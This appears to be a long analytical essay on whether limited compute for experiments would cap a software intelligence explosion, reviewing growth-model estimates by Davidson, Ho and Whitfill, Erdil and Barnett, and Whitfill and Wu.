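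A company's budget is not a very reliable guide to ε in an intelligence explosion. The split between salaries and compute reflects expensive human labour, and it could change once AI systems make labour abundant. Davidson expects compute's share to rise as compute becomes the scarce input. He argues that if researchers could think ten billion times faster, more thinking would add nothing, but any additional chips would be used immediately. If compute's share did rise, the threefold cut would be too small.

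He also gives a counterargument, which assumes that an experiment is informative only if it uses nearly as much compute as the frontier training run. Frontier runs have grown about as fast as the compute available for experiments, so under this assumption the number of informative experiments developers can run has stayed roughly constant, and past efficiency gains came from adding labour. If hardware and the size of frontier runs were both fixed, that number would also stay constant, and the historical return to labour would still apply. More hardware contributed to past gains only to the extent that experiments of a given size, such as one on the scale of GPT-3, stay useful as frontier models grow.

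Davidson thinks the largest experiments matter most but smaller ones still have some value. He therefore reduced his estimate of r by only a quarter to account for compute no longer growing, whereas Ho and Whitfill made a two-thirds reduction. They disagree mainly about how growing compute contributed to past research, and records of total spending cannot settle this.

### Easy gains at each new scale

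Besides allowing more experiments, hardware growth may have raised the historical r by making easy gains available at each new scale. With fixed hardware, there are no new scales to provide such gains. Davidson estimated this effect in an online exchange with Greenblatt, as one of several adjustments to the computer vision estimate of 1.4. He doubled that estimate to 2.8 because developers can use more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. He settled on a factor of 2 because small machine learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. He then raised r to 4 to account for improvements made after training, such as better prompting and software that lets a model use tools, and lowered it to 3 to account for experiments.

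For the effect of scale, he compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI had found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, had found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson reasoned that a fixed level of performance keeps out the gains that come from moving to ever larger models, so he multiplied r by 9/16:

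3 × 9/16 = 1.7

Finally, he subtracted 0.5 because returns should decline as software approaches its physical limits, which left a median of 1.2. He gave r a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

This range implies a 58% chance that r is above 1. Without the fixed-scale adjustment, the median would be about 2.1 and the chance about 84%, if the last step still reduced r by the same proportion. The result therefore depends heavily on a comparison between two measurements of image recognition, which is weak evidence for such a precise factor. The measurements cover different periods, 2012 to 2022 for Epoch AI and 2012 to 2019 for OpenAI, and use different methods, so scale may explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's method also didn't hold the scale of training constant. It tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which fell by a factor of 44 over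 the period, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the hardware would stay the same and performance would rise.

Davidson also applied the factor to all of r, including the part that comes from prompting and tools, which may depend much less on model size. On the other hand, if the best improvements to language models appear only at very large scales, a 44% cut could be too small. Researchers did not measure how strongly efficiency gains in language models depend on scale until November 2025.

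The doubling for capabilities, earlier in the chain, has even less support. Ho and Whitfill point out that nobody knows how to convert intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers. The returns to intelligence in research might be extremely high, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so r would be lower if intelligence is what research must keep doubling.

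Forethought's report makes a similar overall correction without calculating it step by step. To account for constant hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their best-guess range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They expect r to be near the lower end if progress requires large experiments, and near the upper end if better prompting and tools can produce large gains. On a logarithmic scale, the threshold of 1 is the midpoint of the new range.

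### Experiments that could separate the causes

Ho and Whitfill concluded that further analysis of historical data would add little, and recommended experiments instead. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and observing how much each researcher improves AI software. Historically, companies with more compute also tended to have more and perhaps better researchers. Random assignment removes that correlation, so any consistent difference in results must come from the compute.

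Such an experiment could replace Greenblatt's guess about how much more slowly researchers would work with a tenth of their compute. Assuming λ is 1, a slowdown by a factor of 2.5 would put compute's share at about 0.4, as he assumed, and an almost fivefold slowdown would put it close to the 0.67 from OpenAI's budget. A difference that large should be detectable even with fairly few teams, if the researchers have enough time to adapt to the compute they are given. Someone who suddenly loses most of their compute will at first do worse than someone who has learned to design experiments that need less of it.

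Ho and Whitfill also suggest training models at a range of sizes to find out whether methods that work in small runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a developer with fixed hardware could test many ideas in small runs and save its largest runs for the best ones. This would weaken the case for a high compute share.

Ho and Whitfill's remaining proposal is to separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms. Measurements of efficiency usually combine the two because researchers have mostly compared published models that differ in both. Controlled experiments could vary one while keeping the other constant. Ho and Whitfill would think a software intelligence explosion less likely if most of the gains proved to come from data, although AI systems may also be able to improve data by filtering it or by creating new problems with answers that a computer can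 check.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could help, without running any experiments, by publishing detailed figures on their spending on experimental compute, by research area and over time. They also recommend calculating growth in research effort by averaging the growth of human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. The last of these hardly mattered in the period Ho and Whitfill studied, but leaving it out would overstate r once AI systems do much of the research.

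Even a well-run trial would measure the effect of compute only near today's balance between people and chips. An explosion could multiply the available labour by several orders of magnitude while the chips stayed the same, and compute's share might not stay constant across that change. Ho and Whitfill note that economists designed the growth equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year. They mention an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits how much progress a sudden increase in research effort can bring, but its parameters are harder to estimate. The most important test for the largest models would be to try an improvement in a frontier training run, but that test also requires the most compute, and very few organizations have enough.

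## April 2025: the claim that experiments cap the speed of progress

Greenblatt, Ho and Whitfill combined labour and compute in a way that keeps compute's share constant, which implies that a developer can always speed up research by adding AI researchers. On fixed hardware, each addition may achieve little, but the total speed-up has no limit. In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that there is a limit. The essay is mainly about the wider economy, but it contains what Davidson considers the best objection to a software intelligence explosion.

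AI research requires both thought and data from experiments, which run on chips. If thought and data are complements, so that more of one helps little without more of the other, then adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips will eventually contribute almost nothing. After that, research can speed up only if more chips are made. AI could help make them, but only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that serve it.

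Erdil and Barnett had only indirect evidence that experiments cap the speed of progress. Among the kinds of software they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They also pointed out that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without dramatic acceleration. Neither fact measures how well thought can replace experiments, and they knew of no good estimate of this for AI research.

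Erdil and Barnett therefore used a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. They wrote that at this value a software intelligence explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. They had thought an explosion about as likely as not when they treated research labour as the only input, but once they included experiments they considered it unlikely, though they could not rule it out.

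### The formula behind the cap

Davidson set out the objection in mathematical form, and then replied to it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha) is compute's share at the starting point, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. It is related to the elasticity of substitution by

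σ = 1/(1−ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which compute's share is constant at α. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

The speed cap follows from letting L grow without limit. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the labour term vanishes and leaves

maximum Y = (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) · K

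Davidson set α at 0.5 because AI companies seem eager for both labour and compute. They pay top researchers very high salaries, and their researchers keep asking for more compute. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which he rounded to −0.4. The table gives the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for different amounts of labour with compute unchanged.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited (the cap) |
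|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the cap between about 2 and about 100. Near the bottom of the table, where ρ is close to zero, the cap is extremely sensitive to small changes in ρ. Raising the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.91 (ρ from −0.2 to −0.1) raises the cap from 32 to 1,024, but with ten times today's labour the two values give almost the same pace of progress.

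K multiplies the whole expression, so ten times the hardware gives ten times the cap on an explosion's speed. More hardware does not change how much efficiency must improve before the cap begins to matter, because that depends on the ratio of labour to experimental compute. A developer with ten times the chips, divided in the same way, can run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments. Research then moves ten times as fast, but acceleration ends at the same level of efficiency.

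Davidson could not work out where Erdil and Barnett's "less than an order of magnitude" came from. The growth equation gives one possible derivation. Progress accelerates only while labour's share multiplied by r is greater than 1, and when ρ is negative, labour's share shrinks as labour becomes abundant. If r is 3 and labour's share starts at one half, the return to labour alone is 1.5, which is within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. If AI labour begins at the level of today's human staff and σ is 0.7, labour's share falls to a third once efficiency has risen fivefold, and acceleration stops. With a ρ of −0.2, it stops after a 32-fold gain, and with a ρ of −0.1, after a 1,024-fold gain.

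If millions of AI researchers become available at once, labour may be past that point on the first day. Progress would then jump to a faster pace and slow from there, without ever becoming self-reinforcing.

### Progress after the cap binds

Once extra labour no longer helps, research effort is constant. Writing I for that constant effort, the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = δ I^λ A^(1−β)

and its solution, if efficiency starts at 1, is

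A^β = 1 + β δ I^λ t

In the long run, A grows in proportion to t^(1/β), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the last. Research at the cap follows the same pattern as research by a human staff of fixed size, but runs faster.

Suppose r is 3, λ is 1, the cap is 32 and today's human staff would need six months for the next doubling of efficiency. Even if unlimited AI researchers arrive on the first day, the first doubling takes about six days, the tenth a month and a half, and the twentieth 15 months. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in six and a half months and a millionfold in about six years. With ten times the hardware, it rises a thousandfold in about 20 days and a millionfold in seven months.

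A speed cap makes growth slower than exponential but, unlike an efficiency limit, never stops it. If the cap is low, the result could be decades of steady research instead of an intelligence explosion.

### How far the factory figures carry over

Much of Davidson's reply concerns the evidence for a low ρ. Studies of factories typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. An explosion could multiply labour by several orders of magnitude while experimental compute stayed the same, and nobody has tested the constant-elasticity formula over such a range. Economists like the formula largely because its mathematics is convenient. These are good reasons to distrust a cap of 5.7, but they don't support any other number. If the formula fails far from today's balance, research could stop accelerating sooner than the table suggests as easily as later.

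Davidson also notes that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines at first, but over time its managers reorganize production around the larger workforce. Jones, whose growth equation underlies the models of r, suggested in 2003 that such reorganization explains why Cobb–Douglas (ρ = 0) describes long-run growth well. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize AI research in days or weeks.

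More recent work by Jones, with Tonetti, supports the opposite conclusion. They model an economy that gradually automates its tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Automation accelerates growth in their model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Their "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, are ones that people still do, whereas in an automated AI laboratory the weak link would be experiments. Reorganization may also be slow. Epoch AI has since argued that the tools for dividing and combining the work of many researchers limit how much research effort anyone can absorb at a given time.

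Davidson adds that thought could in principle replace experiments entirely, because enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He knows this is impractical. It also wouldn't help a developer with fixed hardware, because the AI researchers run on chips themselves and would use far more compute than the experiment they were imitating.

His point about quality is stronger. Factory studies measure what happens when a company hires more workers, but AI researchers could also become more intelligent and think faster. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, already above the cap of 5.7 that is supposed to hold for any amount or quality of labour. A cleverer researcher can learn more from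 the same experiment, which is much like having more compute. The formula leaves this out because it treats compute and labour as separate quantities. However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and the gain from choosing experiments well presumably also has a limit.

### Whether the caps are too low to believe

Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe. He asked himself and AI researchers he knew what a company could do with unlimited intellectual work and its current compute. It could optimize every layer of its software, design far better experiments, run many of them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

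This replaces ρ with a top speed, which is also unmeasured, but people who do the research can at least think about it directly. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought had already asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to consider a company with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which is 900 times the labour. The company had separate compute to run the copies, and its other compute kept growing at the usual rate.

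Most of the five said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run, and one said that experiments were already queuing for compute. They guessed that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. In the formula, with α at 0.5 and 900 times the labour, a twofold speed-up implies a ρ of −1 and a cap of 2, while a 20-fold speed-up implies a ρ of about −0.07 and a cap well above 10,000, so the guesses cover almost the whole range in dispute. The midpoint of their range on a logarithmic scale, roughly sixfold, implies a ρ of about −0.3 and a cap a little below 10, which is lower than Davidson finds believable. Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress, so a broader sample might have guessed lower.

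The interviewees disagreed most about how much better experiments would help. One thought many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers able to pick the best ones would gain a great deal. A third thought it would help enormously to avoid conceptual mistakes, such as running an experiment and realizing afterwards that it answered the wrong question. Purely technical bugs matter less in large experiments because researchers usually find them in small trial runs first.

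### Research that needs few experiments

The constant-elasticity formula treats research as a single process limited by its scarcest input. Davidson suggests that AI research may be closer to a choice between several such processes, where progress in the least limited one is enough. If experiments hold back the search for new model designs, AI researchers can work on prompting, on the software that lets a finished model use tools, or on training data. Each kind of work has its own ρ, and a developer would move its effort to whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. A cap could therefore stop an explosion only if every kind of work needed a lot of compute.

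One interviewee said that fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, uses little compute and is limited mainly by a shortage of skilled people. Another proposed organizing AI researchers into a bureaucracy to solve problems that no single model could, then training the next model to imitate its output. That plan still ends in a training run, but most of the effort goes into the thinking that precedes it.

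*State of play of AI progress*, a response to the AI 2027 forecast of very rapid takeoff, is more sceptical about this kind of work. It describes research on training data as a matter of intuition and luck. For instance, while developing the open model Tülu 3, the author's team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved mathematics and reasoning, a result nobody could have reached by steadily optimizing a score. The author thinks current progress depends too heavily on growing compute to sustain itself, and doubts that companies short of chips would give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth. If companies restricted access, K in the formula would be only the part of the hardware base that management released, and the cap would be proportionally lower.

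Having several routes to progress weakens the case for a hard cap only as long as the routes that need little compute keep producing gains. Ord expects the gains from one such route, rewriting the software around a finished model, to run out soon.

### Why Davidson expects the cap to bind late

Within the range that Davidson thinks most likely, the value of ρ makes little difference at first. With 100 times today's labour, progress is 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it is 20 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times as fast if ρ is 0. He concludes that compute probably would not stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. Forethought's earlier report had assumed a ρ of 0, which he now thinks is slightly too high.

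"Late" is somewhat exaggerated for the lower end of his range. With a ρ of −0.2 and an r of 3, the pace relative to a human staff keeps rising for a long time, but efficiency doublings stop getting faster after the 32-fold gain calculated above, which is only one and a half orders of magnitude. With a ρ of −0.1, they keep getting faster for three orders of magnitude.

Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, after accounting for compute bottlenecks. For this estimate, Forethought defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Davidson called the numbers very tentative and was unsure whether he and Epoch AI really disagreed.

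The definition is hard to meet. Suppose again that humans would need six months for the next doubling and that unlimited AI researchers arrive on the first day. A 100,000-fold gain within a year then requires a cap of at least 87 if r is 3, and 380 if r is 2. Even if r is 4, the cap must be at least 44. A ρ of −0.2 gives a cap of 32, which would rule out such a gain unless experiments needed less compute as efficiency improved. Progress could still be large without meeting the definition. With a cap of 32 and an r of 3, efficiency would rise several thousandfold in that year.

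### The abacus objection

The formula treats compute and labour alike, so it caps the benefit of adding either one. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that this can produce mistaken predictions. If AI companies had today's employees but their only hardware was a person with an abacus, an economist could set K and L to 1, apply a ρ of −0.4 and predict that chips performing 10^15 FLOP per second would speed up AI research only about fourfold. Similarly, if the entire field consisted of one slow researcher, the formula would predict that no number of brilliant colleagues could make progress much more than four times as fast.

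Davidson answered that nobody in either world could justify starting from equal shares. With only an abacus, another researcher would add almost nothing and more compute would be extremely valuable, so α would be close to 1. The formula gives sensible results when it is anchored to the present and worked backwards. With today's researchers, a ρ of −0.4 and a hundred-millionth of today's compute, progress runs at about one 18-millionth of its current pace, so restoring the compute speeds up research 18-million-fold.

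That answer deals with the thought experiment but fits history poorly. The commenter estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition. Labour had grown by three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after allowing for crowding. If compute grew by eight and labour by two, the formula anchored to the present implies that compute's share of research effort was 99.6% in AlexNet's day, so hiring 1% more researchers would have sped up the field by 0.004%. The commenter found this hard to believe, and added that the formula also implies companies spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, which seems plainly false. Davidson found this historical argument against the simple formula persuasive, and it moved him further towards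 a ρ above −0.2.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, makes a similar argument without a formula. It compares an ordinary AI company of the near future with one that has the same total compute but a fifth of the staff, nobody of above-median ability and a fiftieth of the time. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the slow company would progress at no more than a tenth of the normal rate. If so, a company with 50 times the staff, all of them world-class and with 50 times as long to think, should be at least ten times as fast as the ordinary one, and their best guess is 20 times. A low cap would require human researchers to happen to be just good enough and fast enough to learn all they can from their hardware.

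A defender can reply that this is less of a coincidence than it seems. Companies balance spending on staff and compute so that neither is badly short, and from that balance, cutting one input usually hurts more than adding to it helps. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of wheat, which needs land and water. A hundredth of the water ruins the crop, while a hundred times as much hardly improves it. They doubt that this asymmetry matters much, again because compute has varied so widely without either staff or compute becoming useless.

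A second defence of the claim is that experiments take time. If each experiment must wait for the result of the last and has a minimum duration, the number of experiments that have to run in sequence limits progress, however much compute is available. The historical argument does not apply to this limit. Davidson expects the limit to apply to some extent, but not to keep progress below ten times today's pace, because no other science seems to have reached a size beyond which more research was pointless.

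The defender's best answer builds on Davidson's argument about past efficiency gains: let K count experiments near the size of the frontier training run, say 1% of it, instead of total compute. A company whose total compute is C_t and whose frontier run uses C_f can afford

E = 100 · C_t / C_f

such experiments. E has probably stayed level or fallen over the past decade, while labour, adjusted for quality and crowding, has grown perhaps tenfold. With changes that small, even a ρ of −0.4 would leave both inputs valuable today, and companies would have to keep buying chips just to hold E steady. Davidson accepts that his commenter's history has much less force against this version, though he still finds a low cap unlikely: evolution produced intelligence through trial and error with almost no thought, which suggests that large amounts of compute are useful even to poor researchers.

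With experiments counted this way, ten times as many chips raise the cap tenfold only if the developer keeps its frontier run the same size. If the frontier run also grows tenfold, E and the cap stay the same.

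## From mid-2025: estimating how much hardware experiments need

Erdil and Barnett's argument used an elasticity of 0.7 that came from data on factories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate from data on AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from 2023.

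Whitfill and Wu put the constant-elasticity formula inside the growth equation. In their model, efficiency gains add AI researchers but leave the compute for experiments unchanged. Whether progress then accelerates depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r must be greater than 1.
- If σ equals 1, labour's share multiplied by r must be greater than 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

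### How prices identify σ

When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to do a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee. The size of the response reveals σ. In the constant-elasticity formula it is

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is compute for research, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises fivefold when σ is 0.7, tenfold when σ is 1 and about 380-fold when σ is 2.58. Whitfill and Wu fit this line to yearly figures. They give each company its own constant, so the estimate relies on changes within companies and not on differences between them.

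Their second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier training run:

E = x · K/T

T is the compute that goes into training, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. As long as x is constant, its value affects neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion. Because each near-frontier experiment costs p · T/x, its price rises when training runs grow faster than chips get cheaper. The equation to estimate becomes

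ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

The first version gives a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Its standard error is 0.34, rising to 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu simulate errors in the underlying data. With the larger error, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9. The second version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with simulated data errors. The larger error gives a 95% range of about −0.9 to 0.7. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

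Both results come from the falling share of research spending that went to wages. If the relevant price is that of a single calculation, which fell, companies bought so much more computation that its share of their spending grew, as happens when buyers can substitute a cheaper input for another. If the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment, which rose, companies spent a growing share on experiments despite the higher price, as buyers do when they cannot manage without something.

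Suppose that wages and staff numbers stay constant, the price of compute falls tenfold, training runs grow a thousandfold, and a company's spending on research compute rises tenfold. Compute per employee rises a hundredfold after a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of compute gives a σ of 0.5, because each experiment costs a hundred times as much and the company runs a tenth as many.

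### Weaknesses in the data

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call this their coarsest variable and acknowledge that it could badly distort the second version. If research compute (K) is always a third of training compute (T), the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second version has no variation from which to estimate that number's effect.

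The assumption also puts almost the same quantity on both sides of the second equation, since K on the left is T/3. In effect, the regression tests whether staff numbers responded to prices once training compute is taken into account. The overlap helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. It also weakens an argument that Whitfill and Wu make against the first version, that adding training compute to a correct equation should not change σ. When K is calculated from T, any error in the compute figures appears on both sides and can change σ even if the first version is right.

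The other variables have problems too. The staff counts, from the business database PitchBook, do not separate researchers from other employees. Reliable wage figures exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, so Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at chip rental rates, partly guessing which chips each company had. One reader calculated that their method implies OpenAI used about $30 million of research compute over 2023 and 2024, when the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Such an error would change the estimate of σ if it grew proportionally larger as compute got cheaper, but not if it stayed the same proportion every year.

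The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute every year. A company that is growing quickly may be unable to hire as many people as it wants, and a large buyer of chips may get discounts. Another reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, though the company spends far more on chips than on researchers. If those guesses are right, its ratio of chip spending to researcher spending is about nine times too high to minimize costs under a Cobb–Douglas function.

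Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate in several ways. The table gives standard errors in brackets. These include the effect of simulated errors in the data, except in the last row, where only ordinary standard errors are available.

| Sample or method | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All data (27 observations) | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards (16) | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
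| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute price adjusted for efficiency | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Using local wages to predict w/p | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as more productive researchers, could have raised both wages and compute use. To address this, the last row replaces w/p with the part of it that local wages for skilled workers can predict. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold of 1.

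### When efficiency gains make experiments cheaper

The adjusted price follows from an objection to the model. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers, but it can also train twice as many test models of a given capability. Forethought had made this point in April 2025, saying that the sceptics' argument depends on holding fixed an input that would grow.

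Let K₁ be the compute for experiments and K₂ the compute for running AI researchers. Research effort is then F(A·K₁, A·K₂). In the constant-elasticity formula, multiplying both inputs by any number multiplies the output by the same number, so

F(A·K₁, A·K₂) = A · F(K₁, K₂)

and the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = δ F(K₁, K₂)^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Progress now accelerates whenever r is greater than 1, even if thinking and experiments are complements. At any moment, there is still a limit to how much more thinking can speed up progress, but that limit rises with efficiency. The hardware base affects only the speed of progress, as in the simplest model of the feedback loop.

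| What efficiency gains multiply | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers only | β < 0 | labour's share × r > 1 | r > 1 |
| AI researchers and experiments equally | r > 1 | r > 1 | r > 1 |

Training efficiency and running efficiency may not improve equally fast. Most experiments involve training, while AI researchers depend on running efficiency. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two limits research, and an explosion requires r to be greater than 1 for both. At the rates Forethought collected, two years would make experiments 8 times cheaper and AI researchers about 100 times cheaper, so experiments would become the scarcer input, though not all of the 100-fold drop comes from software.

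In discussion with readers, Whitfill and Wu accepted the objection and re-estimated σ. If each calculation does more as algorithms improve, the effective price of compute is p/A, which fell much faster than p. Assuming efficiency doubled every eight months, they got a σ of 0.89.

That correction seems incomplete. As they set it out, it divides the price of compute by A but does not multiply the quantity by A. The full equation is

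ln(A·K/H) = σ ln(A·w/p) + constant

Companies increased compute per employee by more than its relative price fell, which is why σ came out above 1. Multiplying both by A moves σ closer to 1 but not below it. If every series followed a steady trend, the published estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 would imply a corrected value of about 1.5. Compute and labour therefore remain substitutes in the first version, though weaker ones.

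The second version needs no such correction. Better algorithms make the experiments more efficient, but they also make the frontier model more powerful, so A cancels out:

E = x · (A·K)/(A·T) = x · K/T

If useful experiments must stay near the size of the frontier run, their number depends only on how the developer divides its chips.

A developer could avoid this limit by using each efficiency gain to train an equally capable model with less compute, rather than to train a more capable one. The compute needed for near-frontier experiments would then fall at the same rate. The number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while their ability stayed constant, and they could later help design a much more capable model. AI researchers might also learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which would raise x.

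There are intermediate cases between a fixed number of experiments and one that doubles whenever efficiency does. Let the number of useful experiments grow in proportion to A^s, with s between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1 and the supply of AI researchers grows faster than this, research effort eventually grows like A^s, and progress accelerates only if

s · r > 1

With an r of 1.5, s must be above two-thirds. With an r of 3, one-third is enough.

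### Automated research on constant compute

A proposal posted online after Whitfill and Wu's study drops the constant-elasticity formula because it is static. The formula describes how the labour and compute available at one time combine to produce research at that time. Even if more thinking barely speeds up this month's work, the ideas it produces can make next month's compute and researchers more productive. Whether progress accelerates depends on this feedback over time.

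The proposed model gives each part of the feedback its own exponent:

dA/dt = δ A^(1−β) (A^s K)^κ (A^q L)^λ

As before, s measures how strongly accumulated ideas stretch the compute for experiments, and q measures how strongly they raise the effectiveness of AI researchers. The exponents κ (kappa) and λ describe how much progress depends on each input. When every researcher is an AI system running on a constant stock of chips, K and L are constant too, and progress accelerates if

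sκ + qλ > β

According to the proposal, q is probably the most important unknown. Nobody can measure it yet, and there is no close historical comparison, because discoveries in most fields do not automatically make the researchers more effective. Estimates for other fields also suggest that β is greater than 1. If so, an explosion would need unusually large values of the other parameters.

Suppose κ is 0.4, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8. If s and q are both 1, the left-hand side is 1.0 and progress accelerates. If experiments must stay near frontier size, so that s is 0, the left-hand side falls to 0.6 and progress slows. If s is still 0 but ideas also make each AI researcher more capable, so that q is 1.5, the left-hand side rises to 0.9 and progress accelerates again.

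The last case is possible only because the model multiplies its two inputs, which amounts to assuming that σ is 1. Better researchers can then always make up for a shortage of experiments. The constant-elasticity formula can also be used in an equation of this kind, as in Whitfill and Wu's model. If σ is below 1 and s is 0, no value of q is large enough, so the model does not settle the disagreement about experiments.

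### Have near-frontier experiments already become scarce?

Davidson uses history to argue against the near-frontier version. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, he writes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. He argues that if such experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed, and it did not.

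The number may not have fallen, and Davidson himself had earlier treated it as roughly constant. The number that a single company can run may also behave differently from the world total. One reader pointed out that a company whose model budget rises from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half of it on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the full size. Davidson replied that companies had probably enlarged their biggest runs faster than their total compute, but he was not confident of this. Whitfill and Wu assume a constant ratio, so their data cannot settle the matter.

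Fewer experiments would not necessarily have slowed progress either, because the number of researchers was growing. Davidson guesses that labour would grow tenfold. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal shares today, research effort would then have risen about fourfold if the number of near-frontier experiments stayed level, and 2.6-fold if it fell to a tenth.

But if efficiency tripled every year, it rose about 59,000-fold over the decade, while effort rose only fourfold. That much effort could have sustained the pace only if β were about 0.13 (with λ at 1), which makes r nearly 8, about twice the highest published central estimate. Anyone defending the near-frontier version must therefore accept either that ideas barely get harder to find or that growing hardware contributed to progress in some way besides increasing the number of experiments.

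Such a high r would make the speed cap much less restrictive. With unlimited AI researchers and the same hardware, progress would start at 5.7 times its present pace, and each doubling of efficiency would take only 9% longer than the last. Efficiency would rise about a hundredfold in the first year, compared with threefold at the present pace. Davidson's argument therefore makes it hard to believe in both a strict experiment bottleneck and ordinary diminishing returns, though it does not prove that small experiments are enough.

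### The compute behind 36 innovations

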